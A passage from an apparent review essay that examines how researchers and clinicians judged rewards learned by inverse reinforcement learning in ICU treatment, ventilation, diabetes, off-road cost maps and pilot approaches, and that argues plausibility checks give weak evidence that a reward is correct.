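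The explanations for heart rate, lactate and creatinine have a similar weakness. Ranges that differed from his own could mean that doctors were not targeting these measurements, and a sensible trend could mean that doctors were protecting them anyway, so only a trend in the wrong direction would have counted against the reward.

His objection about creatinine is more informative because he gave a medical reason for it. Vasopressors and fluids affect creatinine much less than blood pressure, so a reward that puts creatinine first is a strange description of why doctors give them. The problem appeared among the small and intermediate rewards. When the researchers refitted the model, the combinations with extreme rewards stayed much the same but the order of the intermediate ones varied, so the part he objected to may have been an accident of one run. Refitting the model several times would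 have revealed the instability without a clinician.

He could also have been wrong. Doctors may hold back fluids when a patient's kidneys are failing, and a reward that responds strongly to creatinine might reflect that caution. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez do not report testing either possibility or taking a revised reward back to him. They also do not report what he knew about their expectations before he looked.

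They report that the review increased the clinician's confidence in choosing a reward for reinforcement learning, and they argue that expert validation "protects us from catastrophic outputs". The case cannot support that claim, because none of the rewards he reviewed was catastrophic.

### Ventilator weights that the authors read themselves

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, inferred what doctors care about when they take patients off a breathing machine and adjust their sedation. They used 707 admissions from MIMIC-III in which patients received the sedative propofol. The form of the reward came from earlier work and from clinicians at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. They used IRL only to find its seven weights, each between 0 and 1 and summing to 1.

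| Weight | What it multiplies | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | vital signs within a reasonable range | 0.26 |
| C₂ | penalty for sharp changes in vital signs | 0.06 |
| C₃ | taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| C₄ | the patient staying off the ventilator | 0.12 |
| C₅ | penalty for being off it while oxygen measures are outside the guideline | 0.08 |
| C₆ | further time on the ventilator | 0.28 |
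| C₇ | penalty for putting the patient on the ventilator | 0.02 |

The authors concluded that doctors prioritize stable vital signs (C₁) and the cost of each additional hour on the ventilator (C₆). They don't report having a clinician review the weights, though clinicians had helped design the terms.

Reading C₆ as the cost of ventilator time sounds reasonable, but C₆ has a plus sign in the printed formula, so the largest weight rewards keeping the patient on the ventilator. This could be a misprint, but the results fit the formula as printed. Yu and colleagues tried three random sets of weights, and in all three, staying off the ventilator gave a higher reward than staying on it. The resulting policies matched 35% to 46% of the doctors' ventilator decisions, compared with 99.7% for the learned weights, which favour staying on. If C₆ were a cost, its large value should have pushed the policy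 towards taking patients off. A clinician who read only the sentence about the cost of ventilator time would probably have agreed with it.

A clinician might have questioned C₇, the learned penalty for putting a patient back on a ventilator after removing it too early. The penalty is close to zero, even though this is one of the failures the study was meant to avoid. The event is rare, so the records may provide little evidence about its weight.

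Match rates also give little evidence about the weights as a whole. With all seven weights set to 1/7, the policy matched 53.5% of the doctors' combined decisions, compared with 53.9% for the learned weights. Yu and colleagues called it surprising that such different weights performed similarly, but still interpreted the learned set as the doctors' priorities. For sedation, the learned policy also matched doctors better when patients had needed the ventilator more than once (63.4%) than in the cases they classed as expert treatment (44.5%). They argued that this was because experts' reward is harder to infer.

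Later researchers can take the interpretation at face value. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (Templin, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as inferring clinicians' implicit trade-offs in ventilation and sedation, but doesn't mention that equal weights did almost as well.

### Strange rewards that stayed in the paper

Authors sometimes notice that their own result looks wrong. Asoh, Shiro and colleagues, in *An Application of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Medical Records of Diabetes Treatment*, analysed 801 sequences of visits by heart patients to the University of Tokyo Hospital. They sorted each patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, into normal, medium and severe, using cut-offs of 6.0 and 8.0 that a domain expert suggested. The learned reward was 0.98 for medium and 0.01 for each of the others. Taken literally, these rewards mean the doctors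 valued normal blood sugar no more than severely high blood sugar.

Asoh and colleagues called the high reward on the medium level counter-intuitive and checked it by moving nearly all the reward to each level in turn. The log-likelihood of the records was −143,568 with the reward on medium, −159,878 on normal and −162,928 on severe. Medium fit best, but the algorithm was designed to find the best fit, so the check could not show whether the model of the doctors was right. Asoh and colleagues suggested that, because about 65% of the recorded visits were at the medium level, keeping patients there may have been the best that doctors could hope for. They also acknowledged that their model might be too simple, or that it might combine doctors and patients who differed too much.

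The policy derived from this reward gives four groups of drugs to a patient at the medium level and only one to a patient at the severe level. The authors admit that it did not resemble the doctors' policy very closely. They suspected a fault, and the poor match also suggested one, but they kept the reward and called the results preliminary.

*Modelling Information Perceiving within Clinical Decision Support using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ireddy and Kovalchuk, 2024) studied how doctors judge a computer's predictions of diabetes risk. It used 541 assessments in which physicians rated the predictions from 1 to 5 for understandability, agreement and usability. In the model, these are three stages, and a doctor continues to the next stage if the rating is above a threshold and otherwise stops. Combining eight possible policies, four groupings of the data and three thresholds gave 96 reward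 functions, which Ireddy and Kovalchuk interpreted themselves.

Some of these functions put a penalty of 10 on the understandability stage for doctors who continue through all three stages. The authors suggested that information must be easy to understand to score well on usability and agreement. That would explain a bonus for understandability, but it does not explain a penalty well.

Ireddy and Kovalchuk had also used plausibility to choose a setting before they had results to interpret. They set a parameter that penalises large rewards to 0.9 because smaller values gave "no plausible reward as output". If researchers adjust the settings until the reward looks plausible, its plausibility is no longer independent evidence that the reward is right.

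Ireddy and Kovalchuk (2025) followed up on the same assessments in *Simulation Modeling of Clinical Decision Making for Personalized Policy Identification*, inferring separate rewards and policies for medical specialties and individual doctors. At the most lenient threshold, 2, the recovered policy for endocrinologists and general physicians was to stop at every stage. At the strictest, 4, it was to continue at two of the three. This seems backwards. The average ratings for the main specialties were between 3.7 and 4.9, so nearly all their ratings should pass a threshold of 2 and fewer should pass 4. Ireddy and Kovalchuk instead interpreted the policies at lower thresholds as showing how strict or lenient the doctors were. They also attributed one physician's unusual result to "erroneous evaluation scores". Their table lists 19 modelled doctors, but they do not report asking any of them whether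 the description was right.

### Removing treatment that departs from the consensus

If some of the recorded treatment was poor, IRL will learn from the mistakes too. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, tried to remove them by fitting the reward twice. They sorted the conditions of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis into 200 clusters for each disease and inferred a reward for every cluster. Then they calculated how far each recorded treatment fell short of the best available one under that reward, and averaged the shortfall over the patient's stay. In the main analysis they dropped the worst half of the stays and fitted the reward again. Because a stay may involve many clinicians, the method does not identify which clinicians are outliers.

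Early in their analysis, Bovenzi and colleagues judged that IRL tended to focus on "unreasonable states", so they removed extreme values and any cluster with fewer than 10 members. This is the clearest case in these studies of researchers noticing a fault and correcting it, though they changed the data rather than the weights.

The authors assessed the final rewards themselves by comparing average vital signs and laboratory results in the 25 highest-reward and 25 lowest-reward clusters with clinical norms. For low blood pressure, they concluded that pruning had generally brought the best clusters closer to normal. Their figures only weakly support this. Mean pressure moved slightly closer to normal, from 68.64 to 68.75, but creatinine rose from 1.42 to 1.44 and the liver enzyme ALT from 120.9 to 122.5, and both were already too high. In a run that appears to have kept only 20% of the stays,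 the average heart rate in the best clusters rose from 77 to 103.

Bovenzi and colleagues do not comment on two other results in their tables that a clinician might have noticed. In the low blood pressure data, mean pressure was higher in the worst clusters (75.3 before pruning) than in the best (68.6). Pressures in the worst clusters varied widely, so a few unusual clusters could explain the difference. In the sepsis data, the best clusters after pruning consisted entirely of patients breathing 100% oxygen.

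They also compared the pruned stays with deaths in hospital and found no relationship in either disease (p = 0.29 for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis). Stays that the method ranked poorly tended to end in states with lower rewards, but the method had also inferred those rewards. They note that death is a crude measure and suggest using return to normal vital signs or length of stay in future work.

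*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) objects to the idea behind this kind of study, that a clinician who departs from the consensus has made an error. It proposes treating clinicians as teachers and learning from cases in which they override an AI system's recommendation. The objection also matters for plausibility reviews, because a reviewer who shares the consensus will find a reward more sensible once the dissenting cases are removed, whether or not the dissenters were right.

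### Comparing the weights with other evidence

Snoswell, Snoswell and Ye (2024), in *Eliciting patient preferences and predicting behaviour using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied patients instead of clinicians. They used the records of 1,026 patients at an immunology clinic in Brisbane to infer whether people preferred video or in-person appointments. The weights ran from −1 to 1, with higher weights meaning a stronger preference.

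The authors were pleased that some results matched intuition. Patients who needed an interpreter preferred in-person visits (−0.77) to video (−1.00), which makes sense if the interpreter is not with them at home. The authors called the preference of under-30s for in-person visits unusual and left it for future research. They did not reject any weight.

However, they had two sources for comparison besides their own intuition. A separate survey of patients had also found a general preference for video. An earlier statistical analysis of the same clinic data mostly matched the IRL model on which groups miss more appointments, but differed on video appointments and private patients. The model predicted slightly more missed appointments for video, although the authors state in the abstract that their results are consistent with evidence that video can reduce them.

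The disagreement about private patients probably reflects the sample, which contained only eight of them. Those eight also seem to affect the main result. For all patients, the weight for video visits was 0.05 higher than for in-person visits. For public patients alone, who made up more than 99% of the sample, the gap was 0.01 and no longer statistically significant. A clinician reading the weights could not have detected this, because a mild preference for video is plausible either way.

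Learned rewards can also be compared with patient outcomes. In a study of sepsis and diabetes treatment, *Smart Imitator* reports that a learned reward was higher on average for patients who survived than for those who died, although the training had not used deaths. This comparison is a useful check on the overall direction of a reward, but a lenient one, because patients who die usually have worse measurements beforehand, and almost any reward that favours healthier measurements would pass.

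A comparison with guidelines is even weaker evidence if researchers used those guidelines to build the reward. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, included key indicators from treatment guidelines and known mortality factors in their reward, so some of its agreement with a guideline comes from its design. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses written clinical accounts to learn what treatment should achieve. Such accounts could also be used to check rewards inferred from actions alone, if the researchers had not already trained on them.

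### Who judged the rewards

The table covers the studies above whose authors interpreted a learned reward, as well as Chang and colleagues' comparison of linear and curved rewards.

| Study | Who judged, and how many | What they saw | Knew the authors' hypothesis? | Any weight rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, low blood pressure | one intensivist | ranges and rewards of the readable model | not reported | no; one objection left for future work |
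| Yu and colleagues, ventilation and sedation | the three authors | seven weights | yes | no |
| Asoh and colleagues, diabetes | the seven authors, one of them from the hospital that supplied the records | rewards for three levels of blood sugar | yes | no; called counter-intuitive and kept |
| Ireddy and Kovalchuk (2024), diabetes risk | the two authors | 96 reward functions | yes | no; settings that gave implausible rewards were avoided |
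| Ireddy and Kovalchuk (2025), diabetes risk | the two authors | rewards and policies by specialty and doctor | yes | no |
| Bovenzi and colleagues, low blood pressure and sepsis | the eight authors | average measurements in the best and worst clusters | yes | no; some clusters removed beforehand |
| Snoswell and colleagues, appointments | the three authors, with a survey and an earlier analysis for comparison | five weights for each of 15 patient groups | yes | no |
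| Chang and colleagues, low blood pressure | the authors, using clinical guidelines | graphs of two rewards | yes | the linear reward as a whole |

Only one of these eight studies involved a judge who was not an author, and he reviewed a single reward. Only Chang and colleagues rejected a reward, and it was the one competing with their own.

These reports show that people can notice particular faults. The intensivist noticed the creatinine problem, Asoh and colleagues noticed the preference for medium blood sugar, and Bovenzi and colleagues noticed that their algorithm was following unreasonable states. We cannot calculate a hit rate or a false alarm rate from these reports, because nobody knows which of the rewards were wrong. Even the creatinine objection might have been a false alarm.

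A few more reviews of this kind would not help much in estimating how often clinicians notice wrong rewards. Even showing a clinician 10 rewards known to be wrong, which would provide more evidence than the published cases do, would give an imprecise estimate. If she flagged 6, the estimated hit rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 88%.

The published cases are probably also a favourable selection. A researcher who gets a senseless reward can change the features or settings and run the program again, and readers may see only the last attempt. Ireddy and Kovalchuk reported adjusting a setting for this reason, which readers could not have learned from the 96 reward functions alone.

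## Engineers inspecting learned cost maps

A clinician reviewing a learned reward reads a few weights or curves. An engineer reviewing a cost map sees an image of perhaps 10,000 costs, one for each patch of ground around the vehicle, and can compare it with a photograph of the same place. She can spot errors without knowing how the features combine. If the photograph shows a tree on the left and the map shows nothing there, something is wrong. A list of weights can't reveal this kind of mistake because it doesn't show where the reward is wrong.

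### From laser points to costs

Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016), in *Watch This*, learned cost maps for a golf cart that people drove along walkways and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes, England. Two lidars on the cart measured distances with laser pulses and produced a cloud of points. The researchers divided a 25-metre square of ground into cells 25 centimetres wide. For each cell they recorded the average height of the points, how much the heights varied and whether any laser pulse had reached it. A neural network uses these three maps to assign each cell a cost.

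The network learned from more than 25,000 stretches of driving, each about 15 metres long, by 13 drivers over a year. Training uses the maximum-entropy fit from the park example, with a network in place of the single extra cost for grass. The error for each cell is the real driver's visits minus the visits the model predicts. Each correction also changes the cost of ground that looks similar.

The error is zero in cells that neither the real driver nor the predicted routes enter, so the costs of those cells depend entirely on how much they resemble ground elsewhere. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, blame this for noisy areas and artefacts in learned maps.

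In cells that only the predicted routes enter, by contrast, the error can only push costs up. All the maps learned in that second study showed extra obstacles from about 13 metres ahead of the cart, which was the length of the recorded runs. The researchers defended this by saying that the length of the runs defines how far they trust the sensors. An engineer who did not know that length might think the obstacles were real.

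An engineer would also want the road to be low-cost, obstacles to be high-cost and no low-cost cells inside an obstacle. A single stray cell can matter because a planner picks the route with the lowest total cost. Suppose a hedge one cell thick stands between a cart and its goal, and open ground costs 1 per cell while hedge costs 50. Driving straight through crosses 8 open cells and 1 hedge cell, for a total of 58, while going round crosses 30 open cells, for a total of 30, so the planner goes round. If one hedge cell costs 1 by mistake, the straight route through it costs 9 and the cart drives into the hedge. If the map is 100 cells wide and printed 5 centimetres wide, that cell is half a millimetre across and easy to miss.

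### Comparison with a hand-made map

The Oxford researchers already used a map-making rule on their vehicles. It marked a cell as an obstacle if the heights in it varied a lot, treated cells without laser data as impassable, and enlarged every obstacle by the radius of the cart.

Wulfmeier and colleagues had no true cost map to compare with the learned ones, so they tested how well each learned map separated safe routes from unsafe ones. People had driven the safe routes, while the unsafe routes were artificial and ran into obstacles. For each map, the researchers set a cost limit low enough to reject every unsafe route, then counted how many safe routes it also rejected. They also measured how far the routes predicted from each map deviated from the human ones.

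| Map | Distance from human routes (lower is better) | Safe routes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 0.221 | 47.1% |
| Pooling network | 0.230 | 100% |
| Multi-scale network | 0.200 | 20.6% |
| Hand-made rule | 0.284 | 44.1% |

The pooling network condenses its input, which makes it less sensitive to small shifts in position. The researchers inspected the maps and found that the basic network did poorly where laser points were sparse, and that the pooling network gave a smoother map of the same areas. But the smoother map rejected every safe route. The cost limit has to be low enough to exclude every unsafe route, so a few unsafe routes with costs that were too low could have caused this. The researchers noted that they could often easily get the share of accepted unsafe routes under 5%, but that excluding the last few made the map reject so many safe ones. An engineer who preferred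 the smoother map would have chosen the one that did worse on both measures.

Inspection worked better on a large fault. When the pitch angle of one lidar was wrong by as little as 1 degree, anyone could see that the hand-made map filled the space in front of the cart with false obstacles. That map rejected 97.1% of the safe routes. The multi-scale network rejected 52.5%, more than twice the share with correct calibration, but the researchers still considered it usable.

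In the second study, Wulfmeier and colleagues first trained a network to copy the hand-made map and then trained it further on the recorded driving. They showed scenes where the rule behind the hand-made map fails. The rule blocks slopes and underpasses because one cell contains points at very different heights, and it can count stairs as drivable because they are low enough. The network that started from the hand-made map got these cases right and drew sharper obstacles than a network trained only on driving. Its distance from human routes was also smaller, at 0.182 compared with 0.218.

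The sharper look is weak evidence, however. The network began as a copy of a map that engineers had designed, which partly explains why it resembles what engineers expect. The better predictions of where people drove are more convincing, because the hand-made map scored worst on that measure (0.286). The scenes were chosen because the rule failed in them, so they cannot show how often the learned maps fail elsewhere.

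### A map that could be checked against a rule

Pits in a road are useful for testing a map because a driver can follow a simple rule about them. In *Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Traversability Analysis and Trajectory Planning* (2019), Zhu, Li and colleagues learned four maps, each from 320 scenes. They learned the first from real driving on flat road and the second from real driving that avoided pits. For the other two, they assumed a more capable vehicle and drew artificial routes over real scenes with pits. One set of routes crossed a pit only if it blocked the way, and the other crossed every pit on the road.

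The researchers inspected the maps themselves. Trees and bushes had high costs in all four. Pits had a higher cost than flat road in the map learned from drivers who avoided them, and a lower cost than flat road in both maps learned from drivers who crossed them. The cost of pits was lowest in the map whose routes crossed every pit. The researchers took these differences as a sign that the method could learn different behaviours, which was the stated purpose of the experiment.

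One of these results conflicts with its own rule. A driver who crosses a pit only when it blocks the way considers pits worse than flat road. Suppose flat road costs 1 per cell. A clear, straight route is 20 cells long, and another route is 22 cells long, including 6 cells of pit.

| Cost of a pit cell | Clear route | Route through the pit | When the way is clear, the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 19 | goes out of its way to enter the pit |
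| 3 | 20 | 34 | stays on the road |

With a pit cost of 3 and a road cost of 1 per cell, the planner would still cross a pit that blocked the way if the detour took 40 cells, because a direct route with 14 cells of road and 6 of pit costs 32. The rule therefore requires pits to cost more than flat road, but the map gave them a lower cost. The artificial routes may have included too few scenes in which the driver avoided a pit. Writing down the expected order of costs before looking at the map would have made the conflict obvious.

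The map learned on flat roads had the opposite problem and led the planner straight through pits, because its training had not taught it to treat them differently from flat road. A picture of that map on a flat road would not have shown the problem.

### Maps on a vehicle that drives itself

In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) used learned cost maps to drive an all-terrain vehicle. They had noticed that neural networks trained on the same demonstrations can reach meaningfully different solutions, so they trained 16 networks and combined their outputs. For example, 14 networks might give a cell of tall grass a cost of 2 and the other two a cost of 10, for an average of 3. A cautious setting averages only the highest tenth of the costs and gives 10, while a bold setting averages the lowest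 tenth and gives 2. An engineer shown one network's map would see only one of the 16 costs for each cell.

The vehicle drove a 1.6-kilometre course near Pittsburgh with four kinds of map. A safety driver took over if the vehicle was about to hit an obstacle or missed a waypoint by more than 4 metres.

| Map | Distance driven without help | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that treats tall objects as obstacles | 1,465 m | 7 |
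| Learned, bold | 1,482 m | 4 |
| Learned, average | 1,498 m | 3 |
| Learned, cautious | 1,592 m | 4 |

Grass had a higher relative cost in the cautious maps, and the vehicle accordingly drove around patches about 25 centimetres high that it had driven through with other settings. But all three learned maps had nearly the same number of interventions. Their advantage over the baseline is also uncertain, because the paper gives only one count per map. If two maps were equally good, 10 interventions between them would still split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time.

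In the pictures that compare risk settings, Triest and colleagues rescaled the colours separately for each setting, and they warned readers about this. A darker patch of grass therefore has a higher cost than lighter areas of the same picture, but it may not have a higher cost than the same grass in the picture beside it.

Even within one picture, a small difference in cost can be invisible and still decide a route. Suppose gravel costs 1 per metre, a tree costs 50 and the vehicle can take either 120 metres of gravel or a 100-metre short cut over grass. If grass costs 1.1 per metre, the short cut costs 110 and the vehicle takes it. At 1.3 per metre, it costs 130 and the vehicle stays on the gravel. On a 256-shade scale from gravel to tree, the two grass colours would be one shade apart. The pictures also cover much less ground than the route. Each of these maps reached 40 metres in every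 direction, and the vehicle kept making new ones as it moved.

### When the cost can be measured

Members of the same laboratory had earlier built cost maps without IRL. In *How Does It Feel?*, Guaman Castro, Triest and colleagues (2022) defined cost as how strongly the vehicle shook vertically, which a motion sensor can measure. They used human judgement to choose which vibrations to count, before there was any map to inspect. Three people rated 220 five-second drives from 1 to 5 for difficulty, and the researchers picked the frequency range that best matched the ratings (correlation 0.66).

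The researchers then steered the vehicle around their test site by remote control and looked at the predicted maps. As the researchers had hoped, the maps assigned higher costs to grass and large patches of gravel than to smooth dirt. With the learned maps, interventions fell from 7 to 3 on a 400-metre course, from 9 to 6 on a 3,150-metre course and from 11 to 7 on a 950-metre course.

Because the cost could be measured, Guaman Castro and colleagues could also check the values that the colours represented. They drove the same kind of trail at four speeds.

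| Speed | Predicted cost | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 0.093 | 0.038 |
| 5 m/s | 0.163 | 0.055 |
| 7 m/s | 0.201 | 0.084 |
| 10 m/s | 0.195 | 0.106 |

Measured cost kept rising with speed, but predicted cost stopped rising above 7 metres per second. The researchers suspected that they had too little data from fast driving. The predictions were also about two to three times too high at every speed. A viewer could not have found either fault in a picture of the trail, and inverse reinforcement learning has no measured costs to compare predictions with.

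The vehicle had never driven over anything it could not cross, so the learned map had no basis for giving walls or large trees a high cost. The researchers added a separate layer that blocked anything above a set height, and gave unseen ground a fixed cost of 0.5. An engineer who approved the combined map because it blocked the trees would be approving the added layer. In one run, the vehicle avoided grass by taking a dirt path that was as smooth as the intended one. The costs of both paths were reasonable, but the route was wrong and the safety driver had to step in.

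### Who looked, and at which scenes

In all five studies the authors judged the maps themselves, and none reports a review by an outside engineer.

| Study | How they chose the scenes shown | Failures shown | Did driving tests agree with the look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wulfmeier and colleagues, three networks | not explained | false obstacles on the hand-made map; blurred edges on the learned ones | no self-driving test |
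| Wulfmeier and colleagues, copying first | to expose weaknesses of the hand-made map | noise and false obstacles on learned maps | no self-driving test |
| Zhu and colleagues | not explained | flat-road map leading into pits | no self-driving test |
| Triest and colleagues | "representative" terrain, and places where routes differed | an intervention with the baseline | yes for grass; intervention counts barely differed between settings |
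| Guaman Castro and colleagues | a scene with gravel, dirt and vegetation | one run that needed help; costs levelling off at speed | mostly; fewer interventions on all three courses |

These papers showed failures more often than the medical studies did, but many were failures of the baseline method. The two driving studies set rules for when the safety driver should intervene, which limits the driver's discretion. Neither reports whether the driver knew which map the vehicle was using.

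### Robots among people

A map of moving people is harder to inspect. The Milton Keynes maps in *Watch This* deliberately left out pedestrians because a separate step adjusted the cart's speed for them, so an engineer who flagged a missing pedestrian would have raised a false alarm. Triest and colleagues describe a highway driving method by Lee and colleagues that adds time to the map, so a reviewer would have to look at a series of images. That method also pushes the cost of unvisited cells to zero to remove artefacts, which may make the map look tidier where no one drove without adding any information about that ground.

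Some newer robots have no cost map. In *Social robot navigation*, Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues (2025) review learning-based methods for moving through crowds. They note that IRL can infer a reward from recordings of pedestrians, but they also report strong results from end-to-end systems, which turn sensor readings directly into movement commands. Engineers reviewing an end-to-end system can judge only the robot's behaviour.

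### A reward for landing aircraft

In *Quantifying Pilot Operational Deviations Based on Flight Data via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Gao and Zhang (2026) compared a hand-written reward with a learned one, using 3,325 recorded approaches on a route between Lhasa and Chengdu. They sorted each second of flight into one of 27 states, using three categories each for descent rate, turning and change of speed. In the nominal state, the aircraft descends steadily and holds its heading and speed.

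The hand-written reward gave +10 for steady flight and −200 for extreme deviations, values that the authors say "appeared reasonable". They tested how well each reward separated normal flights from 510 synthetic flights with planted faults. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty flight gets a worse score than a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is guessing. The hand-written reward had an AUROC of 0.685. The best score based on the learned reward combined the value of the states a flight visited with how well the pilot moved between them, and had an AUROC of 0.941. The value alone had an AUROC of 0.928.

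These figures do not show that the learned reward can tell expert pilots from others. Chen and colleagues defined experts as the 20% of training flights that spent the most time in the nominal state. Those flights spent 95.4% of their time there, compared with 92.6% for the rest, a difference of about four seconds in an average approach. One feature of the reward was active only in the nominal state, and the test apparently kept only synthetic flights whose fault had cut the time in that state by more than 5%.

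The expert definition, the features and the test therefore all favour a reward that values the nominal state. The share of time spent in that state, computed with no learning, scored 0.926, and a measure of how varied a flight's states were scored 0.936. Most of the gap between 0.685 and 0.941 reflects how poor the hand-written reward was. The authors say that better discrimination is not their main reason for using IRL.

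Chen and colleagues defend the learned reward by choosing experts by a different criterion, how smoothly the aircraft flew. Only 6.2% of flights counted as expert under both definitions, but the two rewards ranked the 27 states almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This agreement is limited support for the reward. The method matches averages over a group of flights, and flights on this route spend about 90% of their time in the nominal state, so almost any large group might give a similar reward. Fitting a reward to the other 80% of flights would have tested this possibility, but Chen and colleagues do not report doing so.

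The learned weights were 1.12 for holding heading, 1.12 for holding speed and 0.69 for a steady descent. Maximum-entropy IRL tends to give smaller weights to things people depart from more often, and pilots leave the steady-descent range far more often than they turn or change speed. A pilot might misread the lower weight as a sign that experts care less about their descent rate. The range, from 400 to 1,000 feet per minute, was partly the authors' choice. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether the frequent departures come from workload, weather, the aircraft's energy or the width of the range.

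Chen and colleagues chose a linear reward so that experts could check every weight. They consulted a senior instructor pilot, who confirmed that the planted faults resembled real unstable approaches, but they do not report asking the pilot about the weights.

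## Whether plausibility reflects the data or the chosen features

The people who find a learned reward sensible have often decided much of its form in advance. In the ventilator study by Yu and colleagues, clinicians helped write the reward's seven terms, and the algorithm could only assign weights between 0 and 1, so none could be negative. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez consulted clinicians to cut 18 measurements to five before an intensivist reviewed the result. Asoh and colleagues took their blood sugar cut-offs from a domain expert.

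If experts pick the features, the ranges and sometimes the signs, those choices may largely determine the result. The experts' approval may then only show that they agree with their own earlier choices.

### What an approval is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a reward is right once a reviewer has passed it:

P(right | pass) = P(pass | right) P(right) / [P(pass | right) P(right) + P(pass | wrong) P(wrong)]

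Suppose a learned reward has a 50% chance of being right, and a reviewer passes 90% of right rewards and 80% of wrong ones. A reward that passes then has a 53% chance of being right (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40)). If the reviewer passes only 20% of wrong rewards, that chance rises to 82% (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10)).

The reviewer recognises a correct reward equally well in both cases. How often she passes a wrong one differs, and this depends on the design of the reward as well as on her skill. When the design makes almost every reward look sensible, even an excellent reviewer will pass most of the wrong ones.

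Adding reviewers may not help. An approval multiplies the odds that the reward is right by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 in the first case and by 4.5 in the second, so it would take 13 approvals in the first case to raise the odds as much as one in the second. This assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. If they all approve a wrong reward because its design hides the fault, approvals after the first add no evidence.

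An objection is more informative than an approval here. In the first case, the reviewer objects to 20% of wrong rewards and 10% of right ones. An objection therefore lowers the probability that the reward is right from 50% to 33%, while an approval raises it only to 53%.

Suppose the data alone determine the signs of five weights, and the signs of a wrong reward are as random as coin tosses. A wrong reward will then match all five signs the expert expects one time in 32. The table shows how much common practices weaken the evidence from such a match, assuming even prior odds that the reward is right and a 90% chance that a right reward passes.

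| How the five signs came about | Wrong rewards that pass | Probability of being right after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The data decided all five | 3% | 97% |
| The reviewer forgave one unexpected sign | 19% | 83% |
| The design fixed three of them | 25% | 78% |
| The researchers tried 10 settings and showed the best result | 27% | 77% |
| The design fixed all five, so every reward passes | 100% | 50% |

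Even the first row is optimistic for medical data, because the weights on related measurements, such as systolic and mean blood pressure, don't have independent signs. Five weights may be equivalent to only two or three independent coin tosses.

### Two rewards from the same records

One way to test the objection is to keep the data and features fixed and change only the form of the reward. Chang and colleagues did this by fitting a linear reward and an additive one to the same 9,404 intensive-care stays, using the same 29 measurements and the same model of how patients respond to treatment. Both rewards matched about 75% of the clinicians' decisions.

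Six of the eight linear weights shown earlier, including those for lactate, consciousness and oxygen, contradict clinical expectations. The paper's supplement describes eight more features, and according to the authors, the linear reward also has the wrong sign for four of them: urine output, the share of oxygen in inhaled air, bilirubin and the liver enzyme ALT. In total, 10 of 16 signs are wrong. Random signs would be wrong for eight features on average, and for 10 or more about 23% of the time, so the linear signs look about as accurate as chance.

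The strongest form of the objection fails because the authors chose the features before fitting either reward, and one of the two rewards still looked absurd.

The additive reward's curves could bend anywhere, and several bent close to values that clinicians use. The reward for INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, fell sharply above 1.1, and the reward for bilirubin changed at 1.2. Matching these values is a harder test than having the right signs, because it is less likely to happen by chance.

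This is the best published case for reading a reward, but counting the drugs each policy gave would also have distinguished the linear reward from the additive one, because the linear reward's policy never gave a vasopressor. The count would have raised doubts about the additive reward too, since its policy gave both drugs more often and at higher doses than the clinicians did. Chang and colleagues suggest that their patient simulator may need larger doses before its predictions change.

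The linear reward may also be less absurd as a whole than its individual weights suggest. The 29 measurements include three blood pressures, two measures of red blood cells and two liver enzymes. Chang and colleagues believe that the linear model made up for its poor fit by reversing the signs of correlated features. If so, a negative weight on systolic pressure could partly cancel a positive weight on mean pressure. It would be fairer for a reviewer to judge how the reward changes when all three pressures rise together, but the paper doesn't report this.

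### A true reward that looks wrong

Chang and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew the true reward. The simulator is a rough model of sepsis with four vital signs, three treatments that can be on or off, and 1,440 possible patient states. They wrote two rewards, computed the best treatment policy for each, and generated 5,000 patient records from that policy. They then tried to recover each reward from the records.

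| Vital sign | First reward is highest when it is | Second reward is highest when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | normal | low |
| Systolic blood pressure | normal | low |
| Oxygen level | normal | normal |
| Blood sugar | in the middle of five levels | at the highest level |

A clinician would reject the second reward, which favours the lowest blood pressure and the highest blood sugar in patients with sepsis. The authors say that their rewards may not be clinically meaningful. In the simulation, however, the second reward is the correct answer, so a reviewer who flagged it as an error would be wrong.

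The additive model recovered the general shape of both rewards. Its distance from the true reward (0 is perfect) was 0.282 for the first and 0.073 for the second. With the same vital signs and the same kind of model, the learned reward looked sensible when the simulated doctors had sensible goals and absurd when they had absurd ones. This is better evidence that plausibility reflects the data rather than the chosen features than real hospital records can provide, because nobody knows the true reward behind those records.

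The simulation was a much easier test of the method than a hospital would be. The simulated doctors always made the best choice, the researchers gave the algorithm a perfect model of the patients, and an additive model could represent both rewards exactly.

In one result that favours the sceptic, the linear model reversed the slope for blood sugar, even though the true reward was linear. This happened when the researchers made the simulated doctors care less about the future by lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5. The resulting policy was still almost as good as the best possible one, earning 0.343 compared with 0.345. A clinician who worries about high blood sugar would find the wrong slope easier to accept than the true one.

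### How the authors read their own curves

The additive reward for the hospital data had oddities too. It gave high rewards to a systolic pressure near 200 and to low oxygen, which the authors called likely artefacts. It also gave a high reward to a heart rate of 20. They acknowledged that this rate was probably too low to deserve a high reward, but did not explain why it got one.

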